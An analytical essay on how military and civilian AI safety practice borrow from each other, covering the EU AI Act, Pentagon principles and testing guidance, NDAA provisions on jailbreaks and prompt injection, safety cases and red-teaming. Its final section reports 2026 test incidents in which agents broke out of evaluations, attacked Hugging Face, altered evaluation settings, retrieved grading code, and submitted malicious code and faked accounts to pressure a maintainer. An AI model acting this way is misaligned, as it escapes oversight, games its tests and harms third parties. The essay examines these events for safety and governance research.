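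The EU's AI Act has a similar boundary. *Article 2* (Mishcon de Reya) excludes AI systems supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether by a government or a private company. *Recital 24* (Mishcon de Reya) justifies this on the grounds that public international law is the more appropriate framework for defence. That law includes rules on whom and what armed forces may attack, but it has no equivalent of the Act's detailed duties for suppliers of high-risk systems, such as those on training data, technical documentation and accuracy.

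The exclusion also covers a civilian system that an army later adopts, with or without changes, according to the end of the same recital as reproduced by DATUREX, a German data protection firm. But a company that sells one system for both military and civilian use still has to comply. If it supplies the same image-recognition program to a police force and an army, it must do the safety work for the police, and the army will probably benefit too. So the Act can influence military equipment indirectly, as long as the company does not make a separate version for defence.

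The Act excludes national security but covers public security, and according to a legal commentary on Verfassungsblog, the two are hard to distinguish. A company that supplies surveillance software to a government might therefore not know in advance which rules apply.

### Borrowing without a legal duty

These exclusions remove a legal duty, but they don't forbid anyone from adopting the civilian rules. European defence ministries adopted civil airworthiness procedures although no treaty required them to. A ministry could do the same with the AI Act's requirements by copying them into its contracts. It could also later remove them, and the civilian regulator would have no power under the Act to object.

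Voluntary borrowing has also gone from the military to the civilian sector. According to Koopman and Widen, *UL 4600*, the American civilian standard for driverless vehicles, took its definition of a safety case from the British defence ministry's *Def Stan 00-56*. Koopman led the drafting of *UL 4600*. The two definitions are almost identical, and both limit the safety argument to a given application in a given environment.

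*UL 4600* changed the provisions around the definition. It counts damage to property and harm to animals as losses, and calls for the total risk of the vehicle as well as the risk of each hazard. It also gives developers considerable freedom by letting their own safety case define "safe".

The borrowed wording, which limits a safety case to "a given environment", relies on someone to keep the system within that environment, as a pilot does by staying out of severe weather. A driverless car has no such person, so it must detect for itself that conditions have changed and respond safely. *UL 4600* adds long lists of unusual conditions for developers to consider, but Koopman and Widen argue that the definition itself needs updating.

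## The view that frontier AI makes commercial laboratories the source

The newest of the five views is that commercial AI laboratories have become the main source of safety practice for military AI. They test their frontier models before releasing them to the general market, so a defence ministry that buys access gets a product with safety features already in place. The Pentagon's documents support part of this view. Its officials borrowed heavily from civilian sources between 2019 and 2025, but mainly from standards bodies and a civilian agency. Some of the laboratories' best-known methods also began in defence.

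### Why a general-purpose model differs from a weapon

A defence ministry that commissions a weapon writes the requirements, reviews the design in stages and runs its own tests before it accepts delivery. The Air Force could make seven companies analyse the same possible accident on Minuteman because it was paying them to design the missile. It could also demand changes before anyone built the parts.

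With a frontier model, the supplier makes most of the comparable decisions before any military customer sees it:

1. The company chooses a very large collection of text and other data, and trains the model to predict what comes next.
2. It trains the model further, with examples and ratings, to follow instructions and to refuse some requests, such as help with making a nerve agent.
3. Its staff and outside testers look for dangerous abilities and weak points, and the company decides whether to release the model.
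4. After release, it adjusts the filters around the model and replaces the model itself, often within months. Customers who take the new version also get its new refusals and faults.

A military buyer still decides where to use the model, which data to connect to it and who checks its output, and it can ask the developer for changes. In June 2025, Anthropic announced versions of its Claude models for American national security agencies that refuse less often when handling classified material. But Anthropic made that change itself, to models it had already trained, and it was better placed than its customers to find out what else the change had affected.

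The armed forces now depend on commercial suppliers for much of their AI. Vincent (2026) reports in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* that eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, agreed in May 2026 to put frontier AI on the Pentagon's classified networks. The Pentagon had already announced GenAI.mil, a generative AI tool for millions of service members, civilian employees and contractors.

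Some officials also expect suppliers to take the lead on safety. In June 2026 Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said that AI companies have a responsibility to safeguard their models against exploitation (Stassis, 2026).

### The practices that come with a model

In a capability evaluation, testers check whether a model can do something dangerous, such as exploit a software flaw or guide a novice through growing a pathogen. They try to get the model's best performance, sometimes with its refusals switched off, because an attacker may later find a way around them.

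Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. With a language model, people or other programs search for wording that makes it misbehave. In 2023, more than a dozen American AI companies made voluntary commitments to the US government that included red-teaming, according to the law firm Covington's *The White House Sets Forth Vision for AI Procurement and Deployment* (2025).

Ordinary testing isn't enough because it can miss rare failures. Suppose a model fails on 1 in 10,000 ordinary requests. The chance that 1,000 randomly chosen requests reveal no failure is 0.9999 to the power of 1,000, or about 90 percent. An enemy who discovers the wording that causes the failure can use it every time. Red-teamers look for that wording directly, but they don't sample at random, so the number of failures they find doesn't give the failure probability needed for a fault tree.

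A safety framework links these tests to decisions. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within nine months. In the early versions, the company names a dangerous capability, such as giving substantial help to someone trying to make a biological weapon, and describes how it will test models for it. If a model reaches the stated level of that capability, the company promises stronger safeguards, such as stricter filters and better protection for the model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned.

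The stated level works as a risk threshold, but it does not usually depend on probability, unlike a risk rating under *MIL-STD-882*. The laboratories mostly act on what the model can do because nobody has good data on how often people would try to misuse it. There is no clear evidence that a defence ministry has adopted a laboratory's framework as its own rule.

The Pentagon has resisted suppliers' usage policies, which list forbidden uses. On 9 January 2026 the Department of Defense, renamed the Department of War by executive order, issued a new AI strategy (Department of War, 2026). Defense One (2026) reports that the strategy requires "any lawful use" language in contracts for AI services, which would leave suppliers little room to forbid uses the law allows. Disagreement over such restrictions led to the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic.

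Suppliers train the models, but a large enough customer can also influence what they train for by making demands about how a model behaves. In October 2026 the Pentagon issued AI procurement guidance to support presidential directives on "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality", according to *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026).

### The Pentagon's AI principles

The Pentagon began consulting the AI industry about ethical principles for military AI before it bought frontier models. In July 2018 it asked the Defense Innovation Board to propose them. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired the board, a group of technology leaders and academics, according to CSET's *Ethical AI Standards for DoD Unveiled at Georgetown*.

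The supporting document for the Defense Innovation Board's *AI Principles* lists the people the board consulted. They include Dario Amodei and Jack Clark, who were then at OpenAI and later co-founded Anthropic, Yann LeCun of Facebook, and employees of Google and Microsoft. The board and its staff also compared the principles that Microsoft, Google, OpenAI, IBM and other organisations had already published.

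The board recommended five principles in October 2019, and the Pentagon adopted principles based on them in 2020:

- Responsible: people use appropriate judgement and remain responsible for the AI and its results.
- Equitable: the department takes deliberate steps to avoid unintended bias that would harm people.
- Traceable: technical experts understand how a system works and how its developers made it, and can audit its data and design.
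- Reliable: each system has a well-defined use, and the department tests its safety and security for that use throughout its life.
- Governable: a system can detect and avoid unintended harm, and people or automatic controls can shut it down if it misbehaves.

The board's list of participants also includes people from the International Committee of the Red Cross and the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, though the board stated that participants did not necessarily endorse the result. More than 20 generals, admirals and senior civil servants then cross-examined the draft. The board acknowledged that its principles overlapped with those of other organisations but wrote that the department "differs in many substantive ways", and it based much of its reasoning on existing military ethics and the law of war.

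Parts of the principles also resemble older engineering practice. DARPA required a radio-controlled emergency stop on every vehicle in its races long before the board asked for AI that people could shut down. The consultation is therefore good evidence that the sectors were in contact, but it does little to show that the laboratories supplied the principles.

An appendix to the board's document advises the Pentagon to reuse commercial test methods and tools where possible, and notes that Amazon and Microsoft already offered secure computing environments. It also identifies a method that would not transfer. Software companies often give a new version to some users and compare their results with those of users who still have the old one, but doing this with a military system would expose troops to unnecessary risk. The appendix suggests learning instead from driverless-car developers, who already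 had to test AI whose failures could kill people.

### The toolkit and its civilian sources

In November 2023, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) released a Responsible AI Toolkit to give project managers the practical instructions that the principles lacked. Its introduction, *Overview of RAI Activities Throughout the Product Life Cycle*, lists three main sources: guidelines from another Pentagon office, the AI Risk Management Framework, and *IEEE 7000*, a civilian engineering standard on ethical concerns in design.

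NIST, the civilian standards institute in the US Department of Commerce, published the AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023 as voluntary guidance. Of its four functions, "govern" covers an organisation's policies and responsibilities, and the other three apply to a particular system. If an army wanted a model to summarise intelligence reports, for example, the project team would "map" the risk by asking who will rely on the summaries and what would happen if one omitted a warning. The team would "measure" the risk by testing how often such omissions happen and under what conditions. To "manage" the risk, someone would decide whether to accept it, add a human check or drop the project.

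Most of the toolkit's more than 70 software tools were standard open-source products from industry. The CDAO expected to replace many of them with military ones and said that listing a tool did not mean endorsing it. A version for generative AI followed in December 2024, with 33 more tools and a guide for deciding whether generative AI suited a task, according to CDAO's *GenAI Toolkit Operationalizes Guidelines & Guardrails Memo* (2024). A companion guide, CDAO's *Defense AI Guide on Risk*, also follows the NIST framework, but using the guide is voluntary.

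The toolkit is clear evidence of spin-on, because the Pentagon names the civilian documents it used. But NIST is a government agency, and engineers from many fields work on IEEE standards, so the toolkit fits the older view that defence borrows civilian rules better than the view that it now borrows from frontier laboratories. The toolkit also didn't displace military practice. In conference slides from September 2025, Johnson (2025), the Pentagon's chief of responsible AI, listed a feature that maps it to *MIL-STD-882E* as well as to the NIST framework.

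### The 2025 assurance framework

Kapusta, Jin and colleagues (2025), most of whom worked at the CDAO, tried to combine these sources into one process in *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems*. They were concerned that separate offices could each approve a system and still miss a danger. In one of their examples, a safety board finds that a robot's mechanical parts are reliable and a security team checks its software for familiar weaknesses, but neither considers that an enemy could make the robot move dangerously by putting a specially designed pattern in front of its sensors.

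Their solution is an assurance case, a broader form of safety case. Its main claim is that the system will achieve its purpose without unacceptable risk, within a defined scope and throughout its life. Developers build the case in three phases:

1. They define the claim, the evidence it needs and the people who must accept it.
2. They test and improve the system until those people accept the case.
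3. They monitor the system in service and reassess it after major changes, after any unexpected new risk and at regular intervals.

The third phase matters especially for frontier models because each update may invalidate earlier evidence. Kapusta and colleagues count retraining among the changes developers must manage in this phase.

Kapusta and colleagues draw on sources from both sectors. They take their definition of an AI system from NIST and their definition of risk from *MIL-STD-882E*. They also adapt the military definition of a mishap, replacing its list of harms with a broader definition of harm that includes harm to society and to the mission. The civilian standards they used include *IEC 61508*, the general standard for electronic safety systems, and *ISO 14971*, which covers risk management for medical devices. Medical-device makers already had a guide to applying *ISO 14971*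 to machine learning.

The paper cites research from commercial laboratories on images altered to fool a classifier, but no laboratory's safety framework. It is also a proposal, and it leaves the developer's own organisation to set the required levels of performance and risk.

### The guidebook on testing AI

The strongest evidence of borrowing from an AI company is in the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), written for government teams that test systems during development. The guidebook recommends that developers supply a "model card", a short document describing the model's purpose and known faults, and a "data card", which records where the training data came from and how the developers changed it.

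Margaret Mitchell and colleagues, most of them at Google, proposed model cards in a 2019 paper that the guidebook cites. The guidebook also refers readers to a Google playbook for data cards. The department advises its testers to treat a detailed model card, a form of documentation that came from a company, as a sign that a contractor works to a good standard.

The guidebook also explains why testers need red-teaming. Engineers usually test a machine at selected points and estimate its behaviour in between. This works for an aircraft because its behaviour mostly changes smoothly with speed and altitude, and physicists know where to expect exceptions, such as near the speed of sound. But a machine-learning model may perform well at two neighbouring points and fail badly between them. The Department of Defense therefore recommends measuring average and worst-case performance separately, and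 using red-teaming to find the worst cases.

The guidebook also advises testers to look for "reward hacking", in which a model scores well in training without doing what its developers wanted. It compares this to an office that rewards staff for the number of forms they process and gets careless work. Researchers at Google, OpenAI and elsewhere, including Amodei, helped popularise the term in 2016. The shared term suggests, but does not prove, that the Pentagon's testers were following the laboratories' research.

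Other parts of the guidebook have different origins. It takes its main steps for handling risk from NIST, and it uses failures of driverless cars to illustrate a way of analysing AI hazards. It also takes the Pentagon's existing requirement that staff check simulations and approve them for a specific use, and extends it to AI models and their training data.

The guidebook offers the least guidance on generative AI, the technology for which the laboratories are best known. It describes the testing of these models as "still in its infancy" and leaves a fuller treatment to later editions. Testing is difficult partly because people use a language model for many tasks it was never explicitly trained to do, whereas developers train most other models for a specific task. Testers must therefore find out which tasks a language model can do reliably, in addition to measuring how well it does a given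 task.

Testers may also have difficulty getting access to data, because contractors may treat their training data, especially artificial data they generated themselves, as valuable property and be reluctant to share it. The Department of Defense warns that this could make testing longer and more extensive, and advises testers to help negotiate access in the contract. If they don't get access, they have to rely more on what the supplier chooses to put on its cards.

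### What Congress required in the defence act for 2026

Congress passes a National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) each year to set policy for the armed forces. Two sections of the act for fiscal year 2026, which became law on 18 December 2025, deal with the security of military AI.

In the first, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025), Congress gave the Pentagon 180 days to write and implement a department-wide policy on AI cybersecurity. The policy must cover threats such as "jailbreaks", which are ways of getting a model to do what it would otherwise refuse, and "prompt injection", in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model will read. It must also set standards for testing, auditing and monitoring, and address the adoption of "industry-recognized frameworks". Congress asked for a report by 31 August 2026 on how well the Pentagon's practices matched those frameworks and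 whether commercial security tools could help.

The list of threats reflects experience with commercial language models, so the section supports the view that defence is learning from industry. But Congress did not say which frameworks it meant, so the Pentagon could satisfy the wording with general cybersecurity guidance, without adopting anything from a frontier laboratory.

The second section, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), requires the Pentagon to develop a security framework for the AI it acquires, covering the weights, training data, source code and evaluation software as well as the finished model. This section is more specific about its sources. As far as feasible, the framework must draw on NIST's "Special Publication 800" series, a set of civilian cybersecurity guides, and extend the Pentagon's existing schemes, including the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC),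 which checks how well defence contractors protect sensitive information.

The strictest requirements must give the AI systems most attractive to skilled attackers protection similar to that of "national security systems", the legal category for government systems that handle matters such as intelligence, weapons and classified information. The Pentagon must then impose the requirements on contractors through its purchasing rules or a similar measure. A laboratory that sells to the Pentagon may therefore have to protect its model weights much as the government protects its own secrets, which would move a security practice from defence into the laboratories.

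Congress also told the Pentagon to weigh the benefits against the drawbacks of slowing AI development. Congress wanted to extend CMMC, but in August 2026 the Pentagon suspended the scheme's second phase, due to start on 10 November, while a task force reviewed the programme, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *DoD Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements as Reform Task Force Reviews Program* (2026).

Section 1533 of the same act could bring more of the laboratories' methods into the military. It requires a Pentagon team to develop a standard way to assess AI models that the department already uses or might buy. Apollo Research's *Seven Provisions in the National Defense Authorization Act* (2025) recommends using existing military test programmes to check whether a model secretly pursues aims its operators did not give it. Testers would compare the results with failure rates that the Pentagon had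 set in advance. Apollo has a stake in the proposal because it carries out such evaluations, but the proposal shows how a laboratory technique could fit into a military process.

### What the laboratories took from government and defence

AI companies can't do all of this testing alone, because someone without access to secret nuclear information may be unable to tell whether a model's answer about a weapon is accurate, or which details are dangerous. Anthropic therefore worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the US agency that maintains the country's nuclear warheads. In August 2025 they announced a classifier that sorts conversations about nuclear subjects into harmless and worrying ones. It was right 96 percent of the time in early tests.

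The agency belongs to the Department of Energy, so this was not simply a transfer from the armed forces. But the agency's knowledge came from making weapons, and a commercial laboratory could not have lawfully obtained much of it elsewhere. The company supplied the model and the software, and the government's specialists knew what to look for.

Other channels involve defence bodies directly. In November 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, then part of NIST, set up a task force to test AI models for national security risks, including nuclear, biological and cyber threats. Its members included the Pentagon, the National Security Agency and the Department of Energy's laboratories. When Britain renamed its own institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, the government said it would work with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, the defence ministry's research organisation. The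 announcement doesn't show how much the laboratory's scientists have contributed to any particular test.

The laboratories' security measures also have roots in government. In 2024 RAND, a research organisation that grew out of a US Air Force project, published five security levels for protecting model weights, ranging from one that should stop amateur attackers to one that should withstand the most capable states. Google DeepMind referred to these levels in the 2025 version of its safety framework. Anthropic loosely modelled the levels in its framework on the biosafety levels that US health agencies set for laboratories handling dangerous microbes. Much of the early work on biosafety took place at Fort Detrick, where the US Army ran its biological weapons programme.

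Red-teaming has the clearest military origin. Prussian officers used red and blue pieces for the opposing sides in their nineteenth-century war games, and during the Cold War American planners called the team that played the Soviet Union "red". Military computer specialists also played the attacker to test software. In 1974 Paul Karger and Roger Schell of the US Air Force described how they broke into Multics, an operating system the Air Force was considering for secret work. Commercial security companies later took up this kind of testing, and AI laboratories adapted it to language models.

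When the Pentagon recommends red-teaming for AI, it is therefore readopting a military idea in a new form. The laboratories still contributed substantially. Karger and Schell looked for faults in code that engineers could read and correct, whereas red-teamers of language models use newer methods to search an almost unlimited range of prompts for faults that nobody can locate in the program.

### How far the direction has reversed

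Model cards and data cards are the best-documented case of a safety practice moving from a commercial laboratory into defence. The Pentagon cites Google's work and recommends the same documents to its testers. But the practice is modest, and it came from general machine learning research some years before the Pentagon's contracts for frontier models.

Capability evaluations have reversed in a different way. The defence ministry traditionally decided what to test on a weapon and saw the evidence as it came in. With a frontier model, the laboratory usually runs the first tests, with or without government help, and uses the results to decide which version to offer. Buying the model is enough to bring about this change, even if the Pentagon does not adopt the laboratory's evaluations.

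Commercial laboratories have considerable influence over military safety, but most of the rules did not originate with them. The NIST framework came from a civilian agency, and the strictest security requirements in the 2026 act follow the government's own requirements. Safety frameworks and usage policies did begin with the laboratories, but they remain company rules, and the Pentagon is trying to limit the usage policies.

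A bill from Senators Jim Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand would require companies with AI contracts worth at least $100 million to tell the Pentagon who can access their model weights, and to disclose any cases in which a model evaded its safeguards or took unprompted actions. According to Vincent, they would have 72 hours to report a national security incident, such as the theft of weights, and seven days to report worrying behaviour once they knew it was serious. The laboratories would still run most of the tests, but the Pentagon would have a legal right to some of the results.

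## The view that frontier AI brings weaker safety standards into defence

Armed forces that rely on commercial laboratories for the first safety tests of their AI need to know how strict those tests are. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) argue that these tests are much weaker than the ones defence already had. In their account, the United States publicly worked out during the nuclear age how much risk it would accept from dangerous technology, and AI developers later kept the terms "safety", "safety case" and "red-teaming" but changed their meaning. A defence ministry that adopts the new versions therefore lowers its standards, and the officials who approve the system may not notice because the terms are familiar.

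The paper comes from the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the large technology companies. It argues convincingly that safety terminology has changed, but it oversimplifies the history of risk thresholds and offers little evidence that any defence ministry has yet accepted an AI laboratory's safety argument in place of its own.

### Starr's thresholds

Khlaaf and Myers West take their idea of a risk threshold from Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the atomic bomb and later on commercial nuclear power. The threshold should reflect how much risk a society will tolerate. Starr thought that in a democracy, engineers should only calculate a risk, and others should decide whether to accept it.

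That decision depends partly on whether one measures individual or societal risk. Individual risk is the yearly chance that a hazard kills a given person, while societal risk is the chance of an event that kills many people at once. Suppose an accident that happens once in 100,000 years would kill 1,000 of a plant's 100,000 neighbours. Each neighbour's yearly risk is only 1 in 10 million, but the town has a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of losing 1,000 people.

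According to Khlaaf and Myers West, Starr observed that democracies weigh both kinds of risk, while autocratic governments and military organisations give too much weight to the societal kind. Khlaaf and Myers West use this observation against AI developers, but it also complicates their own position that military AI should meet established military standards. On Starr's account, those standards come from organisations that give too much weight to societal risk.

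In *Risk Criteria for Nuclear Power Plants*, Starr (1981) also proposed an upper bound of about 10⁻⁴ deaths per person per year, similar to the risks people accept in everyday life, and a design target of 10⁻⁸. Among a million people who all faced the risk, the upper bound would mean 100 deaths a year and the target one death a century. The gap allows for errors in the calculation. A plant designed to meet the target would still be below the upper bound if its risk had been underestimated by a factor of 1,000.

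Starr's abstract also gives the target as 0.1 deaths per million people per year, which is 10⁻⁷ rather than 10⁻⁸. Khlaaf and Myers West repeat both figures in a footnote. The smaller figure is probably right. Starr described the target as about a hundredth of the minimal risk from natural hazards, which is 10⁻⁸ if those hazards kill roughly one person in a million each year.

### How the nuclear regulator chose a number

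American power reactors ran for more than two decades before the government adopted a numerical safety goal. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and its predecessor required reasonable assurance that a plant posed no undue risk, but did not quantify the remaining risk. According to the NRC's 2025 history, *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, nobody had a method for calculating the overall risk of an ordinary American reactor until the Reactor Safety Study of 1975.

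The accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 made the question of acceptable risk urgent. Within about two years, the regulator's advisory committee, an industry association, a reactor company and Starr had all proposed limits. Starr, who by then worked for the electricity industry's research institute, argued that owners would often want more safety than the public demanded, because they wanted to protect an expensive plant. An industry technologist was therefore proposing how much risk was acceptable, much as AI laboratories do now.

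In this case, however, the NRC made the decision, and it did not use Starr's figures. It held two workshops in 1981 with people from industry, universities and public interest groups, published a draft for comment in 1982, tried out a revised version for two years and adopted a final policy in August 1986. The policy says that reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1 percent to the risk of a prompt accidental death for an average person living near a plant, with a similar limit for cancer. If other accidents kill 5 people in 10,000 each year, the limit for prompt deaths is 5 in 10 million. The NRC also said that these goals did not replace its detailed rules and could not be the sole basis for licensing a plant.

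The numbers were less well founded than the procedure. NRC's *Workshop on Frameworks for Developing a Safety Goal* (1981) reports that one panel was surprised that rival proposals set similar limits, because the criteria behind them were "largely arbitrary". Starr had earlier used accident statistics to infer which risks the public would accept, without asking anyone. In 1969 Starr suggested that people accept voluntary risks about 1,000 times greater than involuntary ones, and that the acceptable risk rises with the cube of the benefit. Otway and Cohen (1975), in *Revealed Preferences*, fitted new curves to the same data and got a power of 1.8 for voluntary activities and about 6 for involuntary ones. They concluded that the results depended too heavily on the assumptions.

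Frontier AI developers, by contrast, have mostly set their own limits. But the public settlement came late, after a serious accident, and it covered civilian reactors. Defence largely set its own thresholds, including any it may now be lowering. Under *MIL-STD-882*, a defence official accepts the remaining risk, and the public has no formal part in the decision.

### What the laboratories mean by the same words

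In safety engineering, a system is safe if it does not cause unacceptable harm to the people, property and environment around it. AI developers also use "safety" to mean alignment (getting a model to pursue the aims people intend) and limits on dangerous capabilities. Khlaaf and Myers West object that a safety engineer has to assess harm in a particular place, including harm from a system that is doing the job it was given. A model might follow every instruction and contain no information about weapons, yet still mistranslate an intercepted phone call. They cite reports that Israeli forces used general-purpose models to transcribe and translate intercepted calls in Gaza, although such models are often inaccurate in Arabic.

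The change to "safety case" is more technical. Traditionally, someone sets a threshold first, and the developer then writes a case to show that the system meets it. Under *IEC 61508*, for example, a shutdown system that is seldom needed may fail at most once in 10,000 demands at the strictest level and once in 10 at the lowest.

Google DeepMind's safety framework, as quoted by Khlaaf and Myers West, refers to a robustness target "set based on a safety case". The developer would then use its own argument that the system is safe to set the target which that argument should have to meet. The wording is loose, and the company may set the target through a separate risk analysis, but it would still control both steps. Other developers' claims are vaguer. Anthropic's framework, for instance, referred to showing that a model would not cause "large-scale catastrophe", without giving a tolerable probability.

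The meaning of "red-teaming" has changed too. In computer security, a red team stages an attack to find out whether an organisation notices and responds. AI developers mostly use the term for probing a model for harmful answers, which Khlaaf and Myers West consider closer to stress testing. The meaning had already changed when the term passed from war games to computer security, so a new meaning does no harm by itself. But an official who reads that a model has passed red-teaming may wrongly assume that someone also tested the staff and networks around it.

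Khlaaf and Myers West give less evidence for the last step, in which defence adopts the weaker safety standards. Their main example is Task Force Lima, a Pentagon team that studied uses of generative AI. It evaluated general capabilities instead of starting from traditional safety practice, and led to a new unit for "rapid user-centric experimentation". The Navy's chief information officer had warned in 2023 that commercial models had inherent security weaknesses and were not recommended for operational use.

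This is evidence that the Pentagon was in a hurry, but not that an official accepted a laboratory's safety case where *MIL-STD-882* called for something stricter. The Pentagon's own 2025 guidebook also describes the testing of generative AI as immature. The third step is better read as a warning. The warning also covers civilian life, on the grounds that military standards can set precedents for systems such as energy networks and policing.

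### The safety case before frontier AI

The safety case is a good test of the argument because engineers have moved it between sectors several times. It grew out of British industrial regulation. After a fire at the Windscale reactor in 1957, Britain introduced licences for civilian nuclear sites, and operators came to submit written justifications of their plants' safety to an inspectorate. Operators of large chemical plants had a similar duty from 1984.

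The best-known safety case requirement followed an explosion and fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea, which killed 167 people in July 1988. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the inquiry, recommended that the operator of every offshore installation submit a safety case. Regulations made in 1992 barred operators from running an installation unless the Health and Safety Executive, the independent safety regulator, had accepted its safety case.

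The British defence ministry brought safety cases into its contracts through *Def Stan 00-56*, which it first issued in 1991. The 2004 edition replaced most of the prescribed methods with goals, and required the contractor to give a "compelling, comprehensible and valid" argument, backed by evidence, that the system met them. The method was a spin-on, but the ministry usually accepted the safety case for equipment it wanted to buy, whereas offshore a separate regulator did so.

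Engineers later adapted safety cases to machine learning. With funding from the defence ministry's research laboratory, Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) wrote safety case templates for autonomous systems in a notation called Claims, Arguments, Evidence. Khlaaf co-wrote them, so her later criticism does not come from a belief that safety cases cannot be applied to machine learning. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) uses the same notation to set out how a developer could argue that a model lacks dangerous hacking abilities. The form of the safety case has therefore changed fairly little in its move to frontier AI.

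### A worked example

Suppose an army wants a driverless lorry to carry stores around a base. The ministry rules that its camera may miss at most 1 person in 1,000, because a separate radar also watches the road. A very small part of the safety case might look like this:

- Claim: on the roads of this base, the lorry stops before it hits a person standing in its path.
- Argument: the camera recognises people at 40 metres, and at the permitted speed the lorry stops within 30.
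- Evidence: the brakes passed their tests, and the camera missed nobody in 3,000 trials.

The number of trials is just enough. If a system never fails in n independent trials, one can be 95 percent confident that its failure rate is below about 3/n, which here is 1 in 1,000.

A reviewer then notices that only 200 of the trials involved people in camouflage, whom the lorry will meet every day. For them, the evidence supports only a limit of 3/200, or 15 in 1,000. Bloomfield and colleagues call this kind of objection a defeater. This one is "undercutting", because it removes a reason for believing the claim without showing that the claim is false. A trial in which the camera missed a camouflaged soldier would be a "rebutting" defeater.

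The developer could run more trials with people in camouflage, or the base could require high-visibility vests. More camera trials cannot protect a person who steps out 20 metres ahead, because the lorry needs 30 metres to stop. For that case, the army must lower the speed, fence the road or make a narrower claim.

The reviewer could do all this because the case specifies a place, a job and a tolerable number of misses. A general claim that the lorry is safe would have been much harder to challenge.

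### Nimrod

A safety case can also fail when everyone uses the term in its traditional sense. On 2 September 2006 an RAF Nimrod, a large surveillance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), written for the government by the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave, concluded that the most likely cause was escaped fuel reaching a very hot air duct, a danger created by modifications made decades earlier.

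BAE Systems, the company responsible for the design, had prepared a safety case for the Nimrod between 2001 and 2005. Haddon-Cave considered it the best chance to find the fault before the accident, and called it "a lamentable job from start to finish". The people involved tended to assume that the aircraft was safe because it had flown for 30 years, so the work became a paper exercise. BAE presented the task as finished although it had left more than 40 percent of the hazards "open" and another 30 percent "unclassified". QinetiQ, the independent adviser, did not check the work properly, and the ministry's project team accepted it.

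The Nimrod safety case did not redefine any safety terms. It named a particular aircraft and its hazards, and engineers could have used it to find the fault. But the people who checked it had reasons to want the job finished, and their checking failed. This weakens the suggestion that defence would be safe if it kept the older meanings of those terms.

But the Nimrod safety case also supports Khlaaf and Myers West in one respect. Because it listed specific hazards, Haddon-Cave could later identify which ones BAE had left unresolved and who had signed. An investigator would have much more difficulty doing that with a general statement that a model does not pose a catastrophic risk. Haddon-Cave recommended shorter, plainer documents called "risk cases" and an independent military regulator. Britain set up the Military Aviation Authority in 2010, and it later certified both Watchkeeper and Protector.

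### What the older methods assume

Defenders of the laboratories reply that traditional safety methods need a specified use and known ways of failing, and that a general-purpose model has neither. A fault tree, for example, starts from a named accident, but a laboratory that sells one model to hospitals, software companies and armies cannot list every accident that might result. It also has to consider deliberate misuse.

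Part of this problem is older than frontier AI. *Landscape of AI safety concerns* (Schnitzer, Kilian and colleagues, 2024) describes a "semantic gap" between what a system's makers intend and what they manage to specify. Nobody writes a neural network's parameters by hand, and testing the network in every situation would take an impractical number of samples. The paper proposes breaking each broad concern into smaller ones, and tries this on a design for a driverless regional train. "Lack of robustness", for example, becomes performance in fog or heavy rain, and each part gets a requirement that the evidence either meets or does not. This works because the train's job and surroundings are known.

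Frontier safety cases try to do something similar for models whose use isn't known in advance. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues suggest in *Safety Cases* (2024) that a developer could argue either that its model is unable to cause a catastrophe or that outside controls would stop it. Khlaaf and Myers West criticise this line of work for relying on hypothetical scenarios. Some later work is more concrete. *A sketch of an AI control safety case* (Korbak, Clymer and colleagues, 2025) is about the risk that an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks on a computer by itself, leaks sensitive information while working inside an AI company. Testers would design models to leak data, measure how often the controls caught them, and use the results to estimate the probability of a leak in real use.

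That is close to the traditional form, since it has a setting, a harm and a probability. But it is a sketch about a hypothetical agent, and nobody outside the company sets the acceptable probability. Khlaaf and Myers West make much the same objection to *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli and colleagues, 2025). They accept that the paper is meant to make general safety arguments easier to verify, but point out that it offers no concrete thresholds.

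*Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2024) distinguishes upstream safety, which concerns the general model, including whether it could escape human control, from downstream safety, which concerns a particular use. The laboratories' reply is convincing on upstream safety, but much less so for a defence ministry, which is downstream and can usually say what it wants the model to do.

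An army that uses a model on intercepted calls knows the dialect, the quality of the recordings and who will act on the result. It can therefore set a tolerable error rate and test the whole chain of transcription, translation and choosing which calls to pass on. If each step is right 95 percent of the time and errors are independent, all three are right only about 86 percent of the time. A laboratory's general tests would not reveal that figure. Their results can be part of the army's evidence, but they can't replace the army's own safety case. The assurance framework that Pentagon staff proposed in 2025 takes roughly this approach.

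### The tests of July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents reached systems outside the tests they were taking. In the largest incident, agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, by the evaluator METR (2026), found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the evaluation was scored.

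According to an OpenAI account quoted in *AI #195* (Mowshowitz, 2026), five agents ran commands on the company's research computers on 19 July. They changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code.

In a test run by the British government's AI Security Institute the same month, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) reports that no harm resulted. Institute staff had left internet access on and turned off the model's cyber safeguards. Telling the model that the target was a real, unrelated person did not reduce the rate of attacks when staff replayed the scenario.

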